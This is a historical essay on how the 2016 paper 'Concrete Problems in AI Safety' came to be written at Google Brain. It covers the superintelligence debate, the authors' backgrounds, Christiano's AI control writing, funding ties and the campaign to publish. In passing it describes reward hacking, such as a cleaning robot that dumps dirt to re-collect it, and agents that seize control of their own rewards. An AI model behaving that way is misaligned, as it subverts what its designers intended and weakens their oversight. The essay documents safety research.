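# How "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came to be written at Google Brain

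## Google Brain and the debate over AI risk before 2016

In June 2016 six researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a paper about accidents in machine learning, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of a system. It divided the subject into five research problems that a machine learning lab could start on immediately. The paper lists Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané as members of Google Brain, Google's deep learning research team. It lists Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford University, Paul Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley, and John Schulman at OpenAI, a San Francisco research lab that was then six months old.

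Before 2016, philosophers and nonprofits were the most vocal in warning that humans could lose control of AI. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" drew half its authors from Google Brain, a team whose software already ran in Google's search engine and phones. Many of their colleagues in the field wanted to avoid the subject of AI risk.

### What Google Brain was

Brain began in 2011 as a side project. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who was consulting for Google, had started experimenting with neural networks at X, the company's secretive lab. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training changes the strength of the connections until the program gives useful answers. Ng described the work to Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, in an office kitchen, according to *The Great A.I. Awakening*, a New York Times Magazine history of the team (Lewis-Kraus,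 2016). Dean gave the project a fifth of his working hours and soon suggested adding Greg Corrado, who had a background in neuroscience.

The team still had fewer than ten people when it moved from X to Google's main research organisation. Ng left in the second year and later ran AI research at the Chinese search company Baidu. Geoffrey Hinton, a Toronto professor who had believed in neural networks since the 1960s, joined at about the same time. By early 2016 the team had more than a hundred people, according to Corrado's slides from a talk, *Lessons in practical machine intelligence*. Dean led the team in practice, though his title was senior fellow.

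Corrado's slides described Brain's mission as having three parts: software for deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), research on deep learning, and deep learning in real products. By then, neural networks had cut the errors in Google's speech transcription by more than 20 per cent and let people search their own photos for "ocean" without tagging them first. RankBrain, a machine learning system in the search engine, had become the third most important signal for ranking results. Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails, was an April Fool's joke in 2009 and became a real feature in November 2015. Three months later, it accounted for more than a tenth of the replies sent from the mobile version of Inbox, one of Google's mail apps.

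High Scalability's *Jeff Dean on Large-Scale Deep Learning at Google* describes this closeness to product teams such as Android as a critical difference between Google and companies that kept their researchers away from product work. The closeness was also profitable. Lewis-Kraus reports that the head of X once said Brain had covered all of X's costs. In February 2016, four months before the safety paper appeared, Dean and Corrado approached the director of Google Translate at lunch and proposed replacing his entire system with a neural network. The new version was live by November.

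Google stated in late 2017 that Brain's researchers set their own agendas and decided how far to engage with existing products. The statement comes from a page that ends by inviting job applications, so it should be read with some caution, but Lewis-Kraus, who spent months in the team's offices in 2016, also counted its members among the freest employees in the company. Dean (2017), in *The Google Brain Team*, named publication at the leading machine learning conferences as one important way the team judged its own research, and counted 27 accepted papers at three of them for 2016. A Brain researcher could therefore take up an unusual subject without asking a product manager, but the opinion of other machine learning researchers still mattered a good deal.

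Google owned a second AI lab, DeepMind, which people often confuse with Brain. DeepMind was a London company that Google bought in 2014, best known for AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Brain was Google's in-house team, with most of its staff in Mountain View, California. Tom's Hardware's *Google Brain AMA*, a summary of a question-and-answer session that Brain held on Reddit in August 2016, describes friendly but limited contact between the two. A Brain intern had helped to shape a core component of AlphaGo, Brain staff had helped DeepMind switch to Google's machine learning software, and the teams met regularly about healthcare, but distance prevented much further collaboration. Google merged them only in 2023. *Concrete Problems* came from Brain, and none of its six authors gave DeepMind as an affiliation.

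### Three terms from machine learning

In older AI programs, a programmer wrote the rules. A rule-based cat detector might require four legs, whiskers and pointed ears, so it would reject a Scottish Fold, a breed with drooping ears. In machine learning, the programmer supplies data and a score instead of rules.

The score, which training is meant to improve, is the objective function, a formula that measures how well the system is doing. In *Transcript*, an interview that Conn (2016) published for the Future of Life Institute, Amodei gave the example of speech recognition, where the formula can be the share of words that the system gets wrong. Training adjusts the network to reduce this share. But the formula covers only what its designers put into it. When a phone takes dictation, turning "can" into "can't" counts the same as turning "a" into "the", even if the first error matters more to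 the person dictating.

Supervised learning is training on examples that people have already labelled. Engineers might show a network many photos, each marked "cat" or "not cat", and adjust its connections whenever it gives the wrong answer. After enough photos, it will usually recognise cats in new pictures. But it may still have learned something different from what its trainers intended. Lewis-Kraus describes a Google image network that could not always identify a dumbbell without an arm attached, because every dumbbell in its training photos had one. The engineers fixed this by adding pictures of dumbbells by themselves.

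In reinforcement learning, an agent, meaning a program or robot that takes actions, learns by trial and error instead of from labelled answers. It collects a reward when its actions go well, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. A robot vacuum cleaner might earn a point for each bit of dirt it picks up, and so learn which routes around the furniture earn the most. Amodei told his interviewer, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, that reinforcement learning in particular had drawn his attention to safety, because people use it for robots and self-driving cars, and Google had just announced that it was using the method to control power in its data centres. When an agent makes a mistake, it has already acted, whereas a photo network has only produced a wrong label.

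### The dispute over superintelligence

The debate that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" joined in 2016 had started in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine with human-level intelligence would be followed fairly soon by one far beyond it, that such a machine could gain enormous power, and that the result could be disastrous for humanity unless its makers had given it the right values. He thought this would be very hard to do, so work on it should begin early. In machine learning terms, the worry is that a very capable agent will pursue the wrong objective function. The usual example is a machine built to make paper clips that ends up treating people the way people treat ants.

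Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reached a wide audience for a work of philosophy. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it, as Brundage notes in his review, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*. Brundage also complains that people often misdescribed what Bostrom and his admirers had claimed.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released an open letter supporting research on AI that is "robust and beneficial". The letter was based on a list of research topics drafted with the help of people who had attended a conference on the future of AI that year. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives the full list. Its first author, Stuart Russell, is a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook, which made it harder to dismiss the document as the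 work of outsiders. The letter had nearly 7,000 signatures when the article appeared in print, and Amodei and colleagues put the number at 8,600.

Most of the short-term list would have alarmed nobody. It covers unemployment, the liability of self-driving car makers, autonomous weapons and privacy. Its computer science part has four headings, three of which come with a question in plain English:

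- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification. ("Did I build the system right?")
- Validity means making sure that a system which meets the specification does not also do things nobody wanted. ("Did I build the right system?")
- Security means keeping unauthorised people from manipulating it.
- Control means keeping a person able to step in once the system is running. ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

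In their discussion of validity, Russell and colleagues return to the vacuum cleaner, using an example from Russell's textbook. A robot that is rewarded for the amount of dirt it cleans up, and that can empty its own container, will keep dumping the same dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. The designer should have rewarded a clean floor. The example has the same structure as the paper-clip story but doesn't involve superintelligence.

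The contentious part was the long-term list, which concerned systems that might one day surpass people at most mental tasks. Russell and colleagues did not claim that such systems were close, but argued that few researchers could confidently call the chance of building them negligible. They recalled that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. In their view, even a small chance justified a modest investment, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. Some of the proposed research was very different from anything a machine learning lab did. One topic was how to verify a system that rewrites itself. Russell and colleagues point out that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a formal system cannot be used in the obvious way to confirm that another of similar power is reliable.

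Andrew Ng gave the best-known reply. When the website Fusion asked him about the danger in an interview early in 2015, he said that he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. The interview is now available as Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*. *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* quotes more of his answer, in which he said that Mars might well be crowded and polluted some day, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He was still using the comparison in March 2016, when Fortune (2016) reported him as saying that he did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one.

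Ng's joke rested on an argument. He thought that existing systems were too limited to reveal much about dangerous ones, which might be hundreds or thousands of years off. In a Quora answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he added that almost all the economic and social value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, meaning programs that label and transcribe rather than agents that pursue goals. He also told Fusion that translation programs had read far more English and Chinese than any person could in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people did. The translation example was soon out of date. By Dean's figures, Brain's new Translate system closed up to 85 per cent of the gap with human translators for some pairs of languages before the end of 2016. Ng's broader point about agents still held, because the new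 system was also supervised.

Other critics challenged Bostrom's reasoning. In October 2014, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the book in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014). He found several flaws and objected above all to the idea that ethical behaviour would be especially difficult to build into a machine. If ethics is no harder than the rest of intelligence, people who can build an intelligent machine can probably make it ethical too, and there is less need for a separate research programme decades ahead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that had worked on the problem for years, replied in 2015 with *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. MIRI argued that Davis was attacking stronger claims than Bostrom had made. Bostrom never said that an intelligent machine would be easy to build, or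 that one would be omnipotent. The correction seems fair, but it does not answer Davis's objection about the difficulty of machine ethics.

Neil Lawrence, a British machine learning professor, published a discussion of Bostrom's book in 2016. Amodei and colleagues cite him and Davis as critics who had noted that talk of extreme scenarios can become needlessly speculative and imprecise.

Within machine learning, the most damaging criticism of the warnings about AI risk was probably that they were imprecise. Researchers in the field build their reputations on experiments, and nobody could run an experiment on a superintelligence. Most of the people raising the alarm also came from other fields. Amodei told Baum in their interview that he had found Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thought-provoking, but he described both as outsiders to machine learning, and he thought that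 researchers should for now stick to the kinds of system that people were building.

The field also had an embarrassing history of inflated expectations. In the 1950s the US Navy expected an early neural network, the Perceptron, to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. Hinton admitted to Lewis-Kraus that "we oversold it" when neural networks came back into fashion in the 1980s. Researchers who had lived through the slump that followed had reason to wince at talk of all-powerful machines. Lewis-Kraus concluded after his months at Brain that the paper-clip fear rested on a misunderstanding of how neural networks operate, and that biased data was the greatest danger for the moment.

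The mood lasted past the paper's publication. Conn watched the White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016 and noticed that researchers often insisted the talks should deal only with short-term issues, then brought up control, transparency and bias when they described their own work. At Brain, Dean took a middle position that August, telling the Reddit session that he was not worried about an "AI apocalypse" but did have concerns about AI safety and policy, as Information Age reported.

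The two camps were partly arguing about different things. The insurance comparison answers the objection that the danger is too unlikely to worry about. Ng's objection was that nothing useful could be done about it yet, which someone can believe while accepting that the danger is real. Persuading a researcher like Ng would require problems that people could already work on, using the systems that labs had. Steinhardt and Christiano had both written informally along these lines before 2016. Amodei and colleagues made this the premise of their paper, writing that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents".

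## The six authors and the earlier writing they drew on

In early 2016, three of the six authors were doctoral students, and Chris Olah had left university without a degree. Two of the students, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, had already written about AI safety on their own websites. The six authors credit that informal writing as an inspiration for parts of their paper.

### The three authors at Google

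Dario Amodei trained in biophysics, then moved into machine learning at Baidu, in the lab of Andrew Ng, the best-known sceptic about AI risk. There he worked on Deep Speech 2, a neural network that transcribes English and Mandarin.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" draws on the earlier speech recognition work in several places. A speech system trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones, yet it often assigns high confidence to its wrong transcriptions. Amodei and colleagues mention that some of them had seen this while training such systems. They cite Deep Speech 2 in support of one possible remedy, training on many kinds of data at once in the hope that the system will cope with new kinds. They also propose an experiment to build a speech recogniser that can detect when its transcriptions are uncertain, and to test it on noisy and accented speech.

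Olah took a stranger route, which he described in *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. As a teenager he belonged to HackLab, a community technology space in Toronto. When the city hosted the G20 summit, police raided another member's house, found a hobby chemistry and electronics lab, and decided that the man was making bombs. Olah, then in his first year at university, went to the bail hearings and took notes. He later took a year off to attend the whole trial, where the man was acquitted of every charge.

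In 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, a program for people under 20 that gave him $100,000 and two years to work on his own projects. He did not go back to university. He told his interviewer that the money mattered less than the approval, because the adults in his life stopped objecting once someone else had endorsed his plans.

Olah became known for explaining machine learning with drawings. By his own account, he was not exceptional at illustration or in his knowledge of the field, but for a while he may have been the best person in the world at combining the two. At Brain he was second author on the 2015 article that launched DeepDream, a program that exaggerates whatever a neural network faintly detects in a picture, until dogs and eyes appear in the clouds. The same technique can expose what a network has wrongly learned. It produced images of dumbbells with arms attached, which showed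 that Google's image network had learned to treat arms as part of a dumbbell.

He told 80,000 Hours that he had been obsessed for years with how neural networks do things that no programmer knows how to write a program for. He wanted to understand this both for safety reasons and because he found it so odd. The paper gives this subject little space. Amodei and colleagues list transparency, meaning the study of what complicated systems are doing inside, near the end with privacy, fairness and other related topics, rather than among the five problems.

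Dan Mané, the third author at Google, was an engineer at Brain. He worked on TensorBoard, a tool that displays what is happening while a neural network trains.

Olah and Amodei had met years before they worked together at Brain, where they had adjoining desks. Their friendship and proximity readily explain the collaboration. Their names come first on the paper, with a note that they contributed equally, but the paper does not record who wrote which passage. It also does not record who thought of the fictional office-cleaning robot that illustrates all five problems, though Olah is a plausible guess because he had spent years making technical ideas easy to picture.

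### The three authors elsewhere

John Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning. He was finishing a doctorate at Berkeley and had helped found OpenAI in December 2015. An agent that changes its behaviour too much after one batch of experience can ruin what it has already learned, so in his best-known work at the time, he and his co-authors limited the size of each change. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites his research in arguing that agents could learn to predict their own rewards, because many existing methods already contain a component that does something similar.

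Steinhardt was a doctoral student in machine learning at Stanford. Part of his research was on estimating a model's error rate on new data that nobody has labelled with the right answers. This requires some assumptions, for instance that different parts of the model make their mistakes independently. If the assumptions hold, the pattern of agreement and disagreement between the parts indicates how often they are wrong. The paper covers this work at length in its discussion of distributional shift, the difference between training data and the data a system meets in use. The discussion also draws on econometrics, where statisticians have long worked with models they know to be incomplete.

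Christiano was a doctoral student in learning theory, the mathematics of what an algorithm can learn and how much data it needs. He finished the degree in 2017, according to Filan (2021). Of the six, he had written the most about how to keep very capable systems under control.

### Steinhardt's essay on short-term and long-term safety

Steinhardt published *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* on his blog in June 2015. Writing mainly for other AI researchers, he split the dispute over AI risk into two questions: whether AI deserves the same care that engineers give to other technologies, such as bridges, and whether it deserves extra precautions.

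He answered yes to the first question even for the near future. Good engineers want systems that are transparent, modular and robust, and that work under assumptions people understand. In his view, machine learning had no good methods for achieving any of these. He thought the answer to the second was probably also yes in the long run, because highly capable systems could create dangers that ordinary engineering does not address. He added that he expected AI to do more good than harm.

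This division makes the subject much easier to raise with a sceptic, because someone who finds superintelligence far-fetched can reject the second claim and still accept the first. Much of the research that follows from the first claim would improve existing products anyway. The division is also a partial reply to Ng, who complained that nobody could do productive work on the problem yet. Steinhardt agreed that it was reasonable to ask whether the discussion was premature, but thought researchers already understood some of the risks well enough to start.

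Amodei and colleagues adopted this way of arguing. They cite the essay for the point that accidents can happen in almost any branch of engineering but may matter more in AI. Near the end of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", they describe their research as "robustly useful across a broad variety of potential risks, both short- and long-term".

A second resemblance appears in the discussion of distributional shift, where they say some of them find it helpful to think of "machine learning with contracts". In software engineering, a contract is a promise about how a component will behave if certain conditions hold. Most machine learning systems come with only a very weak contract, which is that they work if the data they are used on looks just like the training data. That condition is hard to check and rarely true. The idea is close to Steinhardt's demand for well-understood assumptions, although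 he did not invent it, and the paper also credits other researchers for it.

### Christiano's "AI Control" posts

Christiano's blog, *AI Control*, was more technical and more speculative. By "control" he meant getting an AI system to do what its owners would actually want. The website Arbital hosted copies of the posts. One of them, *Problem*, starts from what he called the steering problem, which asks whether someone given a machine with human-level mental abilities, but unable to look inside it, could write a program that uses the machine and is as useful as a well-meaning person with the same abilities.

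He then made the question precise by choosing one ability, which he called episodic reinforcement learning. A learner goes through a series of separate episodes. In each it interacts with surroundings it does not know, and at the end it receives a number as its reward. To judge the learner, Christiano compared it with some fixed way of behaving, X. If *r*(A, *t*) is the reward that the learner A earns in episode *t*, and *r*(X, *t*) is what X would have earned, then

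regret = sum over all episodes of [*r*(X, *t*) − *r*(A, *t*)].

A is competitive with X if the regret is small for every possible series of episodes. If a human clerk would score 1,000 points over a hundred tasks and the program scores 980, its regret is 20. "Human-level" can then be defined as competitive with a particular human, without a theory of intelligence or consciousness. The size of the regret indicates how much training the program needs before it catches up.

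Christiano chose reinforcement learning mainly because any algorithm that does well across a wide range of real environments can also do well in a series of rewarded episodes. So if people can build powerful AI at all, they can probably build a powerful reinforcement learner, and a safety method that works for such learners requires few assumptions about the future. He also thought reinforcement learning was the hardest case, because a good learner might become very effective at acquiring resources, while nobody knew how to make it use them in a way its owners would like.

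Many people hoped that the methods for making AI useful would be developed before dangerous agents were. Christiano thought this would probably happen, but he still wanted to have a better answer. He argued that researchers understood reinforcement learning well enough to start relevant experiments immediately. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" makes the same claim about all five of its problems.

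"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" draws most clearly on earlier writing in its discussion of scalable oversight, the problem of keeping a system to its true goal when checking against that goal takes too many resources to do often. Much of that discussion covers semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent sees its reward only some of the time. A footnote states that this material "draws heavily on an informal essay" by one of the authors and links to Christiano's blog. The same part of the paper cites older machine learning research for its other approaches, such as having a top-level agent delegate to lower-level ones.

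Christiano's influence may also help explain why transparency got so little room in the paper. In Arbital's *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, he advised researchers to assume only that they could train a system to do well on tasks where they could give it feedback, and not to rely on strong assumptions about how it represented the world internally. Olah, by contrast, was betting that people could learn to read those internal representations with enough effort. The two positions are compatible, since researchers can plan for not understanding a system's representations and still try to understand them. But all five problems in the paper concern what a system does and how people train it, which is much closer to Christiano's approach.

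MIRI, a Californian nonprofit, also used Christiano's blog for its machine learning research agenda that year. Taylor (2016) cites Christiano for the argument that safety techniques must keep working as systems become more intelligent, or a gap will open between what people can do safely with AI and what they can do efficiently. MIRI's resulting standard was much stricter than Google's. It looked for guarantees that might seem extreme in ordinary machine learning, such as a system that makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. The same posts could therefore lead to quite different research programmes, so the emphasis on small experiments must have come at least partly from elsewhere.

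"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also drew on informal sources besides the two blogs. It cites a 2012 post by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, "The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed", for the idea of an agent that has little effect on its surroundings. It also cites Daniel Dewey, who had worked at the same institute, on agents that seize control of their own rewards. Amodei and his colleagues thought these groups had paid too little attention to modern machine learning, but used some of their ideas.

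### Open Philanthropy and the money behind the work

By 2016 Dewey was working for Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving. In May of that year Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation, announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that it would make the subject a major priority. He thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that within 20 years AI would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had. He worried about both deliberate misuse and accidents, though he did not think the systems of the day posed these dangers.

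On 22 June, within days of the paper's release, Karnofsky recommended it to anyone who wanted to know whether the problem was tractable, and wrote that four of its six authors were "friends and technical advisors" of Open Philanthropy. He did not name them, but two were Amodei and Christiano, whom Open Philanthropy identified as technical advisers when it made a grant to OpenAI in 2017. Olah and Steinhardt are the most likely candidates for the other two.

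The advisers seem to have had a real effect on the funder. For a long time Karnofsky's biggest doubt had been whether anyone could do useful work so early. He wrote in May that conversations about open technical problems had helped to change his mind. His post then lists some of those problems:

- agents that try to take direct control of their rewards
- behaviour with unreasonably far-reaching effects
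- differences between the reward that designers write down and what they intend
- large changes in the data that a system receives
- several challenges arising from Christiano's blog

Most of the paper's contents are recognisable here, six weeks before it came out. Only safe exploration, the problem of trying new actions without causing a disaster, is clearly missing. Karnofsky also wrote that Open Philanthropy was working with its technical advisers to identify the most important "concrete, known technical challenges".

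The funder may have taken its ideas from the researchers, which would explain the overlap at least as well as the funder having ordered the paper. Steinhardt and Christiano had published their ideas in 2015, and Karnofsky was reporting what his advisers had told him. The paper's acknowledgements list him, Dewey and their colleague Nick Beckstead among 20 people who offered discussion and comments, not among the nine who gave detailed feedback. On 24 June, Karnofsky added a link to the paper to his own post, as a better account of the technical problems than he had given.

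Christiano's support came mainly from a grant programme run by the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2015 open letter. Elon Musk provided most of the programme's money and Open Philanthropy co-funded the call for proposals, so a little of Open Philanthropy's money probably reached the paper indirectly. But an expert panel chose the grantees, and Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy would not have taken part if its own nontechnical staff had been choosing. Christiano did a smaller share of his work as a contractor at OpenAI and for Theiss Research, a nonprofit that handles funding for independent scientists. The acknowledgements list no outside money for the other five authors.

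These ties do help to explain how people at four institutions came to write together, and why a funder with no machine learning lab of its own could endorse their work so quickly. They also mean that Karnofsky's praise was not independent. He had already worried in May that Open Philanthropy might be in an "echo chamber", with its closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community reinforcing its views. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.)

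To test those views, Karnofsky's team had asked to talk with 35 AI researchers it did not already know well, looking especially for sceptics. It held 25 conversations, about three-quarters of them with senior researchers or tenure-track academics. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, and most of the researchers seemed broadly supportive, though few had thought much about the subject. The result is encouraging but not very strong evidence about the field, since several prominent researchers the team suspected were highly sceptical had declined to talk.

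## Drafting the paper and winning support inside Google Brain

Amodei and his co-authors wrote the paper in the first half of 2016. Days after its release, Amodei told an audience that he had got together with his collaborators "in the last few months". He was probably speaking at a workshop on AI safety and control on 27 June, since Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists him among that day's speakers. The problems must have taken shape by early May, when Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy included most of them in a blog post. Brain's members led the project, according to OpenAI's short notice of 21 June, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016).

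No drafts or internal emails are public, so the rest of this account relies mostly on what Amodei and Olah have said since. Amodei at first described the paper as filling a gap in the research literature, but years later he and Olah talked much more about persuading people.

### Amodei's account in 2016 and 2017

In the interview that Conn published in August 2016, Amodei said he had begun by looking up what others had written. He found a fair amount of work on the failures that worried him, but it was scattered across largely unconnected areas of machine learning. Much of it concerned particular applications, and a lot of it predated the recent advances in neural networks. He thought the field needed a review that brought this work together and set an agenda for what to do next.

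The aim of organizing a scattered literature explains some parts of the paper better than others. Amodei and colleagues cite about 170 works, and their discussions of safe exploration and distributional shift are largely reviews of earlier research. They found much less to review on negative side effects and reward hacking, and they describe their suggestions there as preliminary and not fully fleshed out. If Amodei had only wanted to organize existing work, he could have left those two problems out.

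He also named three things that had made him worry about machine learning systems. One was speech recognition, his specialty at Baidu. He gave the details a year later in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017). A system trained on 10,000 hours of American speech until it transcribes Americans perfectly will still do terribly with a British or Indian accent. Engineers can add more accents to the training data, but Amodei wanted general principles, or at least statistical guarantees, so that nobody would have to rediscover the problem in each new car or drone.

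Another was a 2015 incident in which Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas. The last was reinforcement learning. His example was the control of power in Google's data centres, but that system can't have influenced the paper much. DeepMind had developed it, and Google announced it in July 2016, a month after the paper came out, though Amodei may have heard about it earlier inside the company.

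Amodei was blunter with Wiblin about the people he had hoped to reach. He had followed the AI safety community for a while and wasn't happy with how it described the problem. Its members talked about utility functions and incentives very abstractly, with many hidden assumptions, and he couldn't see what a researcher was supposed to do about it. He said machine learning researchers mostly thought AI safety was about machines rising up against their creators, and those who knew better still worried that discussing it would feed such fears. He called this "a silly state of affairs".

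His answer was to find what he called a short-term bridge, something researchers can test now that is similar in concept to a topic that is abstract or lies in the future. Nobody could experiment on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's) because nobody could build it. But a weak agent in a video game can also pursue a badly chosen objective, and its designers can observe the results. He also thought it was important that researchers not mention AGI constantly.

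Amodei took this approach in his June talk when he brought up Andrew Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars. He agreed with a lot of it and said that it might not be worth worrying about overpopulation on Mars yet. But people could study overpopulation on Earth, and if they did it well, some of what they learned might one day apply to Mars. As with Steinhardt's essay, a sceptic could accept this argument without conceding anything about superintelligence.

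### The "political project"

Amodei told the story more flippantly in *Building Anthropic*, a conversation published in late 2024 by Anthropic, the AI company he and Olah had founded with several colleagues. He said the paper had been his way to "procrastinate" from another project at Google, though he no longer remembered which one. He and Olah had decided to write down some open problems in AI safety and connect them to the machine learning of the day, which he said was "almost a strange idea" then.

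Another founder described a much more deliberate effort. He called the paper "almost a kind of political project", because a lot of people didn't take safety seriously at the time. He remembered the plan as collecting problems that people would agree were reasonable, many of them already in the literature, and then finding credible authors at several institutions. He also recalled talking to 20 researchers at Brain over a long period to build support for publishing the paper.

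The speaker is almost certainly Olah. A post about the recording on the web forum LessWrong, *Anthropic leadership conversation*, lists seven participants, of whom only Amodei and Olah were authors of the paper. Amodei had also just said that Chris knew the story. A machine-made transcript of Anthropic's recording attributes the passage to the voice that another founder addresses as Chris, although it mislabels speakers elsewhere.

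Brain had a little over a hundred members at the time, so 20 conversations would have covered a good part of the team. The conversations also suggest that Olah did not take publication for granted, since a routine paper on image recognition would not have required him to build support.

Because Anthropic's founders started a company devoted to AI safety, they have some reason to remember "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as a turning point. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and the company's president, listed it among the safety research that the founding team had done together, though most of that team did not write it. But Dario Amodei had already told Wiblin in 2017 that he was trying to change the minds of colleagues who doubted that anyone could do concrete safety work yet, so the founders did not add the wish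 to persuade later. The story that the paper began as procrastination is consistent with this, since a paper that starts as a distraction can still become an effort to persuade people.

The founders also described the attitudes Olah faced. Jared Kaplan, a physicist who had discussed the paper with Amodei, got the sense that the AI winter, the long slump after earlier promises had failed, had left researchers "psychologically damaged". They seemed to feel that ambitious ideas were forbidden. This made safety hard to discuss, because worrying about powerful AI requires believing that AI could become powerful. Amodei agreed that there were things people could not say in 2014, and he blamed a fear of risk that industrial labs had copied from universities.

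One founder, apparently Olah again, said that scientific caution can mean taking a technology's possible harms very seriously, or avoiding the arrogance of assuming that the technology will work. He thought the second idea had dominated AI, and compared the field to nuclear physics in 1939, when Enrico Fermi resisted talk of an atomic bomb because it seemed crazy, while Leo Szilard took the bomb seriously because he feared it. A researcher who thinks like Fermi hears a warning about AI as a boast that the technology will work. The paper's modest examples make sense as a way around this, since readers can worry about a robot knocking over a vase without believing in a breakthrough.

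Olah was much more critical of the problems themselves. He said that the list "hasn't held up that well" and that these were not really the right problems, but he didn't say why. He still thought the paper was important as an exercise in building consensus. His own subject, transparency, was not among the five problems, so he may judge the list more harshly than other researchers would.

Amodei had never presented the five problems as a complete list. He told Wiblin that very powerful systems would almost certainly have problems of their own, but he doubted that anyone could identify them yet and preferred to start with problems people could already see. He allowed that the work might turn out to be ordinary machine learning with no bearing on later systems. In that case, he reasoned, nobody could have worked on safety any earlier, and little would be lost.

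By 2022 he had moved somewhat closer to the sceptics. He told the Future of Life Institute that models with at least some of the properties that worried him had appeared only in the previous couple of years, and perhaps had not existed five years earlier. Amodei and colleagues had said in 2016 that their problems were ready for experiments, so his later remark makes Ng's complaint about timing look more reasonable than it does in the paper.

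But Olah's verdict seems too harsh on scalable oversight. In 2017 Amodei and Christiano, with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, published a method in which an agent learns its goal from people who compare short clips of its behaviour. Amodei presented it to Wiblin as progress on reward hacking and on the oversight problem. In the founders' conversation, applying such human feedback to language models is given as the whole reason for making those models larger. At least one of the five problems therefore led to a method that Anthropic's founders still regarded as central.

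### The people the authors thanked

The acknowledgements are the best evidence from 2016 of who saw the paper before it came out. Amodei and colleagues thank 29 people by name but do not say where they worked. The table groups some of them by their employer in mid-2016.

| Employer | Gave detailed feedback | Offered discussion and comments |
|---|---|---|
| Google, including Brain | Greg Corrado, Peter Norvig, Rif Saurous | Jeff Dean, Quoc Le, Geoffrey Irving, Blaise Agüera y Arcas |
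| DeepMind | Shane Legg, Laurent Orseau | Greg Wayne |
| OpenAI | Ilya Sutskever | Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba, Ian Goodfellow |
| Open Philanthropy | none | Holden Karnofsky, Daniel Dewey, Nick Beckstead |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | none | Jessica Taylor |

Most of the others were academics, including Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a Berkeley doctoral student who worked on agents that learn what people want.

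The Google names include several people whose opinions would have mattered most. Dean and Corrado had been at Brain from the start. Norvig was a research director at Google and Stuart Russell's co-author on the standard AI textbook. Agüera y Arcas ran a machine intelligence group in Seattle. All four had a chance to comment on the paper, whatever they thought of it. Managers who have commented on a draft are less likely to object to it later, so asking for comments may have been part of Olah's campaign.

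The seven Google employees identified in the acknowledgements are far fewer than the 20 researchers Olah remembers talking to. Even if a few of the less familiar people listed also worked at Google, the acknowledgements must omit many of those researchers. He may have needed some of them only to agree that the paper should be published.

The DeepMind names suggest that Amodei and colleagues discussed the paper's contents with researchers there. Legg had co-founded DeepMind, and Orseau had just written a paper about agents that people can safely interrupt. In a footnote, Amodei and colleagues credit Wayne with the idea of a "reward autoencoder", which would encourage an agent to behave so that an observer could easily work out its goal. The method might also discourage side effects, because the goal of an agent that causes a lot of unrelated damage might be harder to work out.

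Taylor's name is more surprising, because her institute did the kind of abstract work that Amodei had found hard to act on. The authors evidently wanted to hear from that side too. They consulted people ranging from longtime worriers about AI to Google managers, but they do not thank the best-known sceptics, including Ng and the two critics they cite on speculative talk about AI, Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence.

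Some of the early praise also came from this circle. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute who had given detailed feedback, called the paper a "milestone" in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain* (Krakovna, 2016) on the institute's website.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" ends its acknowledgements by thanking the Brain team for its "supportive environment" and for "encouraging us to publish this work". Authors rarely mention that their employer encouraged them to publish. Given Olah's story about the 20 researchers, the phrase suggests that the campaign had succeeded. It could equally be politeness, since acknowledgements wouldn't normally mention colleagues who opposed publication.

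### Why a product lab published it

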